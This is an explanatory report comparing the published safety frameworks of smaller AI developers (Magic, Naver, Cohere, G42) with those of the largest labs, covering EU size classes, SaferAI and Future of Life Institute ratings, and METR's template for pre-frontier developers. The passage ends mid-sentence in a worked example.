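# Credible Safety Frameworks at Small and Mid-Sized AI Developers

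## What a safety framework is, and which developers count as small

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for severe risks, meaning harm on the scale of a disaster, and what it will do if a test shows danger. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy. It defined severe harm as roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. These policies mostly don't cover bias, misinformation or customer privacy. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI uses the name Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses Frontier Safety Framework.

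Most safety frameworks share a simple form, whatever they are called. The company names a severe risk, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon. It sets a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which that risk would become real, and tests its models to see whether they have reached it. If one has, the company must put safeguards in place, and if it can't, it must stop. People in the field call this an if-then commitment.

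METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) works through the biological case. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could guide someone through the lab work of making a dangerous pathogen. Its developer would have to keep users from getting that help, whether by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or limiting access. The developer would also have to protect the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make up the model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without those restrictions. If the developer couldn't keep users from getting the help, it would withhold the model, even from its own staff. If its security was too weak, it would protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with such abilities until its security was strong enough.

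Something close to this happened in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Several companies released new models with extra safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. Nobody had shown that the models were dangerous. Anthropic (2026) describes the same predicament. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't establish that the risk is high either. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they end. Even a company with plenty of money to spend on testing can therefore find it hard to determine whether the "if" in an if-then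 commitment has been met.

### From one company's policy to a summit pledge

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and METR, which had advised on it, published a general account of the idea a week later. Anthropic modelled the policy loosely on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each higher "AI safety level" brought stricter rules on security and release, and the company promised to pause scaling its models or delay their release whenever it could scale them faster than it could meet those rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

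In May 2024 the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had also agreed to publish safety frameworks focused on severe risks. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alongside Cohere, Inflection AI and Mistral AI, companies a small fraction of their size. Four more organisations joined later. Every signatory agreed to publish its framework in time for the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

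The text contains eight commitments, most of which restate the if-then form in more careful language. Signatories are to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They describe the safeguards that will keep risks below those thresholds and the steps they will take if a model reaches one. In the extreme, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risks below the thresholds. They also promise to keep improving these practices. The remaining commitments concern accountability. Signatories assign responsibilities and "sufficient resources" inside the company, report publicly on how they are carrying out the pledge, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. A company may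 withhold details from the public if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, but it should still share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments and appoints no inspector. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". This definition matters for smaller developers because, on a literal reading, a signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders has promised nothing about how it will handle that model. Some companies in that position published frameworks anyway, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025.

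Since then, California, New York and the EU have begun to require some frontier developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026 and, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, dropped its commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that some of its old promises made sense only if competitors matched them, because a cautious company that fell behind would not improve safety. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a list of public but non-binding goals. A later revision noted that Anthropic remains free to pause if it sees fit. A smaller developer that modeled its framework on the 2023 policy today would be promising more than Anthropic now does.

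### Few people, little compute, or behind the leaders

METR designed its 2023 list of safety framework components mostly for major developers trying to push the frontier (the level of the most capable models at a given date). It thought that everyone else could have a much simpler policy. This leaves open which developers that includes, because a developer can be small in at least three ways.

A small developer can have few staff and little revenue, which limits what it can do about safety. It may have few people to design and run tests, no one who knows biology, and no security team.

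A developer can count as small because it uses little training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers rarely publish this figure, so outsiders estimate it. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training data) and then by six. By this rule, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^24 operations. Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do, and EU law uses it to classify models.

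A developer can also count as small because its models trail the frontier. Of the three senses of "small", this one bears most directly on danger, because a threshold in a safety framework concerns what the model can do, not the size of the company.

A small company, low training compute and less capable models often go together, but they don't have to. A well-funded company with a few dozen staff can rent enough computing power to train a very large model, and a conglomerate with thousands of employees may choose to train only modest ones. Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, come nearest to being small in every sense. Both have a fraction of the largest labs' staff and revenue, train on less compute, and have less capable models. Naver, which runs South Korea's best-known search engine, and G42, a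 technology group in Abu Dhabi, also trail the leaders in compute and capability, but both are large companies with their own lawyers, engineers and data centres. Neither could easily blame a thin safety framework on a lack of resources. Mistral AI, in Paris, is a mid-sized company whose models trail the best, but it trains very large models, so a rule based on compute may count it as large while a rule based on staff would not.

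Trailing the frontier also gives limited reassurance, because the frontier moves. A developer one year behind in December 2026 has models about as capable as the best of December 2025, when several leading companies had already added safeguards against biological misuse. In 2023, Anthropic considered and rejected a version of the argument that a trailing model adds little danger when better ones are on the market. Its policy measured risk against what people could already do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, for fear that each developer would point to the next one and all of them would lower their standards. A trailing model can also add danger if the better ones have filters and monitoring and it has neither, because a person with bad intentions would then do well to choose the weaker model.

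### The European size classes

EU law defines company size using only the first of these meanings. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, added two size classes to the Act, and the amended *Article 3* takes their definitions from existing European Commission recommendations.

A small or medium-sized enterprise, or SME, has fewer than 250 employees and either a yearly turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million, in the summary that the European Parliament (2026) gives. A small mid-cap is a company that has outgrown that class but has fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, the ceilings in a Commission recommendation of May 2025 that the Council of the EU cites. The point of the second class is to avoid what European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap”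 companies* calls a "cliff-edge", where a growing firm's obligations jump the moment it stops being an SME. Under the amended AI Act, small mid-caps share in support that used to end there, such as priority access to regulatory sandboxes, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes. (A sandbox is a scheme in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision.)

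Under these definitions, a company needs to meet only one of the two financial limits, turnover or balance sheet, so an AI startup can hold a lot of money and still count as an SME. A company with 100 employees, €5 million in sales and €400 million of investors' money in the bank has a balance sheet nine times the SME limit, but on these figures it is an SME because its turnover is well under the limit. It could spend most of that €400 million on a single training run.

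The figures may also confuse readers of the business press, because the EU is adopting a wider mid-cap class for other laws. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the European Parliament approved limits of under 1,000 employees and either €200 million in turnover or €172 million on the balance sheet, but that the Council had yet to give formal approval. Those limits would apply to laws on areas such as data protection, batteries and fluorinated greenhouse gases, while the AI Act refers to the Commission's earlier recommendation. A developer with 900 employees could therefore soon count as a small mid-cap for its data protection records but as a large company for its AI models.

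### What would make a small developer's framework credible

A small company can release a dangerous model. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and later improvements to its safety policy won't reach the copies. This is the argument against simply exempting companies below a certain size. But applying the largest labs' frameworks to everyone is also a problem, because those frameworks presuppose resources that smaller developers may lack. A developer without them may stop training its own models, leaving only a few very large companies doing so, or it may copy the framework's headings and never use the document.

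Even Anthropic, the first company to adopt such a policy, has struggled to keep up with it. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 review of the first year, which found that one round of tests had finished three days late. More seriously, some tests had lacked basic elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. For example, testers had not let the model reason step by step or had not taken the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be very low, perhaps correctly. But a developer with two or three people on safety that adopts the same procedures should expect to miss more of them. METR has since drafted a template for such companies, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, which starts with preliminary tests that take few resources.

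A safety framework of any length is credible if readers can predict from it what the company will do, the company has the means to do it, and outsiders can find out whether it did.

Whether a reader can predict what a developer will do under its framework depends on the wording. "We will take appropriate measures if a model poses significant risks" allows any conduct. Anthropic's 2023 policy was more exact about at least one danger, that of a model copying itself and surviving without human help. It listed a set of tasks and set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate, so a reader who knew a model's score on those tasks would know what the company had committed to do. The Seoul text also requires that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

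Size affects a developer's means, which are its money, people, skill and time, but there are some promises that no developer can keep. Anthropic's 2026 account cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A promise of such security would be empty whether it came from a startup or from Google.

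METR included accountability in its original list of components, by which it meant that people outside the company can verify that it is keeping its commitments, or at least notice if it isn't. They might do that through published test results, an external evaluator with access to the model, or a regulator with the power to request information.

A framework can pass all three tests and still be too weak. For example, a company might promise to run one named public benchmark before each release and publish the score. Anyone can predict what the company will do, the company can afford to do it, and outsiders can check that it did, but they may learn very little about whether the model is safe. Credibility in this sense is a minimum, because a company can make a meaningful promise without promising enough.

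## What smaller developers have promised, compared with the largest labs

Of the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks by December 2025, four are smaller developers: Magic, Naver, Cohere and G42. Their frameworks differ from one another much more than the largest labs' do. Magic mostly promised to write a fuller policy once its models became good enough at programming. Naver promised to test on a schedule but has since dropped the schedule. Cohere left out catastrophic risks and explained why. G42 adopted the largest labs' structure, with capability thresholds and tiers of safeguards.

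### Magic's coding test

Magic published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as people can. As METR quotes it, the policy covers cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, models that copy themselves from one computer to another, and "potentially" biological weapons. For each danger, Magic described a level of ability that would call for strong safeguards. Some of these descriptions are specific enough to debate. For example, one sign of danger for cyberattacks is a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least a factor of ten.

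Magic had no tests for these abilities when it published the policy, but it promised to develop them, with advice from experts, before it deployed frontier coding models. It tied this promise to LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of problems from programming competitions. If a finished training run produced a model that solved more than 50 percent of the problems, slightly better than the best public models at the time, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards to its policy before it released the model or developed it much further. Passing undisclosed thresholds on Magic's private coding benchmarks would have the same effect. If the evaluations weren't ready when a model passed a threshold, Magic would halt development until they were.

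This is a sensible design for a company with few staff. A coding benchmark costs little to run, a company that sells coding models will want to know their scores anyway, and outsiders can repeat the test once the model is public. Magic assumed that dangerous abilities rise with coding ability, so a model with a poor score is unlikely to be dangerous. That assumption is reasonable for cyberattacks but weaker for biology, since a model could learn a lot about viruses without getting any better at programming. The larger problem is that the policy specifies when Magic has to act, but not what it will test or which safeguards it will add, because Magic had not yet decided.

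The trigger is also out of date, since a score of 50 percent was roughly the frontier in mid-2024 and is far below it now. Magic still trains models, and apparently good ones. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), posted in September, reports that the company matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, with about one-fiftieth of the compute and for roughly $0.5 million. (A base model has not yet had the further training that teaches it to follow instructions.) A run ten times larger, at about $4 million, beat every publicly available open base model at predicting text. A coding model built on that base would very likely solve more than half of LiveCodeBench, so Magic should by now have its evaluations ready or have stopped to write them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, has only the original 2024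 policy for Magic, but the list can lag. It also has no entry for the framework that Naver published in July 2026.

### Naver's schedule and what replaced it

Naver's *AI Safety Framework* (2024) divided the dangers of AI into loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". To address this risk, Naver said it would evaluate its frontier models every three months, and sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. Because performance is hard to measure on a single scale, Naver would use training compute as an indicator.

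For misuse, such as help with biochemical weapons, Naver sorted systems into four groups by whether they were general-purpose or built for a special purpose, and by whether they needed strong safety guardrails. It would release a general-purpose system with little need for guardrails and monitor it afterwards. If the need was high, Naver would hold the system back until it had added safeguards that worked. It would open a special-purpose system with little need for guardrails only to authorised users, and would not deploy one that needed strong guardrails.

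The commitment in that last cell is as firm as anything in the largest labs' frameworks, but Naver left itself a lot of freedom to decide which cell a system belonged in. It named no tests or scores, and it described quarterly evaluation as its "goal". The schedule applied only to "frontier AI", which Naver defined as systems with the highest capabilities that exist now or will in the next few years. It set no evaluation cycle for less advanced systems, which it called "hyperscale". Since Naver's models trail the best, it could have decided, without breaking any promise, that none of them needed a quarterly test.

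Naver replaced this framework on 7 July 2026. Its *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) is mainly about services, such as an AI shopping assistant, and much less about the models underneath. Naver argues that the same model can be harmless in one service and risky in another, and that many services now combine several models, some of them from other companies. Edaily, a Korean news outlet, reported that the evaluation criteria, previously based only on performance, now include context. The new criteria are whether a service belongs to a "special domain" (a use that South Korea's AI Basic Act treats as high-impact), how widely people will use it, and how badly it could affect them through threats to life and physical safety, economic loss or unjust discrimination. A high-impact service in a special domain gets an impact assessment before launch and further safety evaluations afterwards.

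This version no longer includes loss of control as a category, the quarterly evaluations, the sixfold trigger, or the cell that ruled out deployment. Naver will decide whether each service meets "our safety standards", which the framework doesn't set out.

Naver set up a dedicated safety centre in March 2026 and now promises regular progress reports and advice from independent experts. For a business that runs search and shopping services for tens of millions of people, the new framework may be closer to what its safety staff do every day. But it no longer counts as a safety framework in the sense of the Seoul commitments, because it doesn't require Naver to act when a model reaches any particular level of ability. The new framework assigns duties to the teams that develop Naver's models, so the company can't attribute this change to having stopped building them.

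### Why Cohere set catastrophic risks aside

Cohere's framework never had such a threshold. Cohere (2025) considers two kinds of risk: malicious use, such as writing malware or material that sexually exploits children, and harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code or a summary of job applications that disadvantages one group. It rates each example by how likely and how severe the harm would be when a business uses the model. It rates discrimination in hiring high on both.

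Cohere knew that other companies' frameworks centred on catastrophe, but it chose to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". Its reason was that studies of whether models will gain abilities such as self-replication, and whether real harm would follow, were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". It added that existing research on biological weapons looked at access to information but ignored the other steps between reading about a weapon and having one, and did not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet.

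The complaints had some basis in early 2025, and the science remains unsettled, as the ambiguous results of Anthropic's laboratory trial showed. But weak evidence about a risk does not show that the risk is low. Several companies responded to this uncertainty in 2025 by adding safeguards, while Cohere treats it as a reason to wait for better methods.

Cohere's other argument is that employers control what their staff do with company software, so it rates malware and child exploitation as unlikely "in enterprise contexts". It admits that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. The argument is sound for a bank that runs a Cohere model on its own servers. It is much weaker for a model that anyone can download and run at home without an employer watching, and Cohere advertises Command A+, which it calls its most powerful language model yet, as "available open-source".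 Cohere often can't see how even its business customers use its models, because it offers private installations that it can't access, and it relies on those customers to do the monitoring.

Cohere's framework does contain a definite rule for releases, which it calls its "bright line". A model is ready when tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the versions Cohere has already launched. The chief scientist makes the final decision, with authority delegated by the chief executive. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the tests that Cohere already runs, and it may work well for the harms on Cohere's list. But it compares each model with the one before it, not with a fixed level of danger. A new model that is far better at planning an attack on a computer network would not count as a regression if it refused harmful requests as often as the old one. A series of models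 could therefore go from harmless to dangerous without any of them failing the test.

Cohere's promises on conventional security are more concrete. Before a significant release, independent testers try to break into the model and the software package that contains it. The company also pays outsiders who report flaws. This was the framework's first version, and METR's list has no later one.

### G42's tiers of safeguards

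G42's framework looks much more like those of the largest labs. METR and SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, both knew those frameworks well and worked on G42's. In its summary, G42 sets capability thresholds for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, and mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. In METR's excerpt, a model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only an introductory knowledge of biology to develop a biological weapon, or if it helps design new weapons with much greater potential for damage.

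G42 grades its safeguards on two scales of four levels each. The deployment scale covers protection against users who would misuse the model. Level 1 consists of basic safeguards, Level 2 adds real-time monitoring, input filters and detection of unusual behaviour, and Level 3 adds adversarial testing and staged release. The security scale covers protection against theft. Level 1 is for models that pose no significant security risk, and G42 could publish their weights. Level 2 has access controls and simulated attacks, and Level 3 has encryption and a rule that nobody can access the weights alone. Level 4 on each scale is for the highest-stakes models, and the summary describes it only as "maximum" protection.

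Separating the two scales helps a company with limited money spend it on the problem a particular model has. For instance, a model with open weights needs no protection against theft, but it may need a lot of testing before release.

If a model approaches a threshold, G42 says it will "implement additional safeguards, modify system behaviors, or limit deployment", and it leaves itself the choice among these. According to METR, however, the full framework also has conditions for halting both deployment and development. G42 promised annual external reviews and a yearly transparency report. It planned to set up governance structures in the first six months, have working safeguards and adversarial testing in place in the next six, and make continuous improvements after that. It published the framework in February 2025, so the last phase should have begun in early 2026. Inception, a G42 company,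 has trained a family of Arabic and English models called Jais, but G42 doesn't say in its summary which of the group's models the framework covers.

### What the largest labs promise in 2026

The largest labs describe dangerous abilities in more detail than any of these four companies, except perhaps Magic, and state how they will respond to each one. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared, the company tracks abilities in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. For self-improvement, "High" means that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer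 as an assistant would.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, names the same dangers and adds harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Before the first external release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it is to each threshold. It also sets an earlier "alert threshold" so that a model doesn't cross the main one unnoticed between rounds of testing. Before releasing a model that has reached a main threshold, Google requires a safety case, a written argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The April 2026 revision added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, likewise adds loss of control to the chemical, biological and cyber risks that Meta covered before.

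The promise to stop became weaker even as the frameworks grew longer. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and METR lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy since then, up to version 3.4. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. But each would stop only if other well-resourced companies, in both China and the United States, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

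Under its current framework, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If other models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", Google reasons, its own release probably adds little risk. Similarly, it may accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches what other developers apply to comparable models. Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out this kind of comparison.

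A smaller developer should be careful about copying such a clause. Google is at or near the frontier, so it will often have few comparable models to cite. A company a year behind will nearly always find one, quite possibly an open-weight model with no monitoring. Under Google's clause, such a company could cross every threshold and still conclude that it had added no risk. As written, Magic's 2024 promise to halt development if its evaluations weren't ready is now stricter than what the largest labs promise to do unilaterally.

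### How SaferAI scored the documents

Comparing frameworks in this way depends a lot on the reader's judgment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), all at SaferAI, tried to make the comparison systematic by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. One criterion, for example, is whether the company has defined the most risk it will accept for each danger, even if only by describing a scenario.

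Each score is a percentage: 0 if the framework never mentions the topic, 10 for a bare mention, 25 for a partial treatment, 50 for a moderate one, and then 75, 90 or 100. A framework scores lower for saying "we may consider" than for saying "we will". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all for consistency. They published their reasoning for every score, with quotations, so a company that disagrees can find the sentence at issue.

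Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33. G42 was third at 24, ahead of Meta at 21 and Google DeepMind at 20. The other three smaller developers scored lowest, with Magic at 11 percent, Naver at 10 and Cohere at 8. The median was 18. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. They call this the "peer ceiling" and take it as evidence that much better frameworks are feasible.

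It is good evidence that at least one company was willing to write down each of those provisions, but weaker evidence that one company could carry them all out. It is weaker still for a company with a small staff, since the study applies the same criteria regardless of size. Some of the gaps, however, have little to do with money. No company scored above 10 percent on finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, which a startup could write down as easily as Google could.

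Cohere and Magic scored low for different reasons. Cohere set no capability thresholds, so its framework contained little that addressed the criteria about thresholds and what should follow from them. Magic set thresholds but put off writing its tests and safeguards. Stelling and colleagues mark down promises to develop a measure later because nobody can assess the measure in advance.

G42's third place needs more care because SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in their footnotes. Their criteria express SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains, so a framework written with SaferAI's advice will probably score well even if the grading is fair. G42's lead also comes entirely from governance. When only the other three groups are averaged, G42 drops to about 20 percent, while Meta and Google DeepMind each have about 23.

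Still, METR's separate comparison supports the view that G42's document is complete. METR looked for nine common elements, including capability thresholds, conditions for halting, and efforts to bring out a model's full abilities in tests. It found all nine in only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. METR also helped G42, so this isn't an independent check, but it's easier to judge whether an element is present than how good it is. The most likely lesson is that a company far from the frontier can get a respectable framework on paper by asking experienced outsiders for help. Nvidia scored 16 percent despite having vastly more money than most of the companies on the list.

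The study's researchers acknowledge its limits. They scored companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a thin document scores lower than a careless one with a thorough document. They also scored whether a framework describes a process, without judging the quality of that process. A company could set a threshold so high that no dangerous model would reach it and still earn marks for having one. The line between ratings such as "partially" and "moderately" addressed is a matter of judgment, so the one-point gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI, or between Meta and Google DeepMind, are not meaningful.

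The standard comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to learn from accidents. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and expect low scores, but they argue that regulators and the public may want the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries. It is a fair way to judge whether the AI industry as a whole is ready for the risks it describes. It is less helpful for judging small companies, because a score of 11 percent doesn't show whether a company with 50 employees has done what it reasonably could.

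Several of the scores are also out of date, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and Naver have replaced the frameworks that SaferAI assessed. Naver's score of 10 percent included any credit SaferAI gave for the testing schedule that Naver has since abandoned.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes a broader index of how responsibly AI companies behave overall. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. Safety frameworks are one domain. The others include the tests companies ran, the harm their products already cause, protection for whistleblowers, and plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's. Seven outside experts read the evidence and graded each domain, weighting the indicators as they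 saw fit.

Anthropic again came first, with a C+. Mistral came last, with an F overall and in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, got a D- and finished two places above xAI, although xAI has published a framework and Z.ai has not.

Z.ai finished ahead of xAI because of its grade for current harms, a C- against xAI's F. xAI did slightly better on safety frameworks, with a D against Z.ai's D-, and also did better on risk assessment. The institute adds that Z.ai's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation and shows little independent leadership on safety. The result suggests that a weak framework counts for little when a company's products are already causing harm.

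The table's second column shows how many of METR's nine elements each framework contained as of December 2025. The third shows SaferAI's score for the framework's text, and the last shows the Future of Life Institute's overall grade.

| Developer | Elements present, of nine | Score for the text | Overall grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | C |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | not graded |
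| Meta | 9 | 21% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | F |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | not graded |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | not graded |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | not graded |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | not graded |
| Z.ai | no framework | not scored | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | no framework | not scored | D- |
| DeepSeek | no framework | not scored | F |
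| Mistral | no framework | not scored | F |

Only five companies appear in both rankings, and their order is the same except that Meta and Google DeepMind swap places. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's narrow lead in their study to more explicit commitments on modelling risks and on monitoring after release, where Google used phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The Future of Life Institute also counts published research, tests and incidents, where Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta. The agreement on the other three companies is not fully independent evidence, because the institute's domain on safety frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI's study.

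The institute's index has its own slant. A company's grade depends partly on whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence, answered the institute's survey, and has a strategy against existential risk. The institute says Mistral's leaders often downplay and sometimes dismiss risks from frontier AI, and it marks the company down directly for this. Someone who shared Mistral's view of those risks would discount that part of the grade, but would find it harder to discount the failing grades for risk assessment and current harms, or the complaint that Mistral's models do poorly on safety benchmarks.

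Neither ranking is enough to judge a smaller developer. SaferAI's study covers four smaller developers but assesses only their documents, and the institute's ranking, which looks at behaviour, includes none of those four.

### The signatories that published nothing

Twelve of the twenty organisations that signed the Seoul commitments published frameworks that METR counts. IBM summarised its existing governance practices but set out no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing at METR's last count: Mistral, Zhipu AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. All six are smaller developers, at least in the sense that their models trail the best. Only four smaller signatories kept the promise to publish, whereas all of the largest labs did.

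The six don't all have the same excuse. Microsoft hired Inflection's founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before the summit, so Inflection may have had no frontier model to write a policy about. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, is still developing models. It answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026 but had no framework when the institute published its index. For 01.AI, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute, METR's undated list is the latest record.

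Mistral is the hardest case to excuse. It trains very large models, and Cohere and Magic both met the same February 2025 deadline with similar or fewer resources. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a framework. Mistral may have an unpublished one, since it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers of systemic-risk models give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. But the Seoul pledge was to publish a framework, so a private one wouldn't fulfil it.

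A company can avoid the embarrassment of a low ranking by publishing nothing. Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework, which allowed SaferAI to score it, and it ranks last. Mistral made the same promise but didn't keep it, and it isn't in SaferAI's ranking. Neither are Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the commitment to publish one.

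## Deciding how much testing a model needs

A full dangerous-capability evaluation takes experts and time. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most such evaluations. A developer with two or three people on safety can't spend a month on every model it trains. Automated benchmarks are far cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the cost of cyber tasks that models could reliably solve at $0.28 to about $15 each, depending on the model.

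With an affordable framework, a developer therefore uses cheap tests to decide when to run expensive ones. Magic's 2024 policy used public and private coding benchmarks this way. METR's template for developers behind the frontier has a fuller version of this approach.

### METR's template, step by step

Under METR's template, a developer starts with "Pre-Frontier Measures", which are mostly benchmark runs during development and before each release. The developer can stay with these measures as long as its models meet three conditions.

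One way to decide how much testing a model needs is to set a general capability threshold. The developer picks broad benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and sets a score for each that is safely below the best models' scores in early 2024. METR leaves the scores blank but gives reference values, such as GPT-4o's 76.6 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

The developer also sets "pre-hazard thresholds" on benchmarks that measure dangerous capabilities more directly. These cover biology, finding software flaws, and the programming skills needed for AI research. The thresholds should be well below the scores of both human experts and the reference models. On ProtocolQA, which has multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures, METR lists human experts at 79 percent and GPT-4o at 57.4 percent, so a developer might set the threshold at 45 percent.

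The last condition is that the model was not specially trained on chemical or biological data, such as biological sequences. A model that designs proteins might do poorly on a general knowledge quiz and still be useful to someone making a weapon. METR warns that such tools may need more than the template provides.

The "Frontier Measures" take effect at once if a model reaches the threshold on any benchmark in either list, or if the developer has trained it on biological data. These measures include full evaluations, stronger security and conditions for halting development. A named person or team runs the benchmarks, and the developer publishes the scores with each release. Every three to six months, the developer also gives an outside auditor its scores and a forecast of when its models will reach a threshold, based on scaling laws (trends in how scores rise with training compute).

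Once the Frontier Measures apply, the developer fully evaluates the model that reached the threshold. It then repeats the evaluation for any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it fully evaluated, and at least once every six months regardless of compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. For example, if a new training recipe gets the same result from half the operations, each operation counts double. The six-month rule exists because developers can improve a model a great deal after its main training run, through further training or better tools.

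The biological-data condition triggers the Frontier Measures, but the sentence defining which models get a full evaluation mentions only the two kinds of threshold. A developer that copies the template should add the biological-data condition to that sentence.

### A worked example

Suppose a company called Larkfield has 40 staff and trains coding models for engineering firms. In July 2026 it adopts METR's template but replaces the 2024 benchmarks with newer ones. It measures general ability with Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic tasks in a computer terminal (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It measures biology ability with ABC-Bench, a June 2026 benchmark for AI agents that *BioTIER* (2026) cites. It measures AI research ability with PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI papers. METR's longer sample policy, *Example Safety and Security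 Framework (Draft)* (2025), lists PaperBench.

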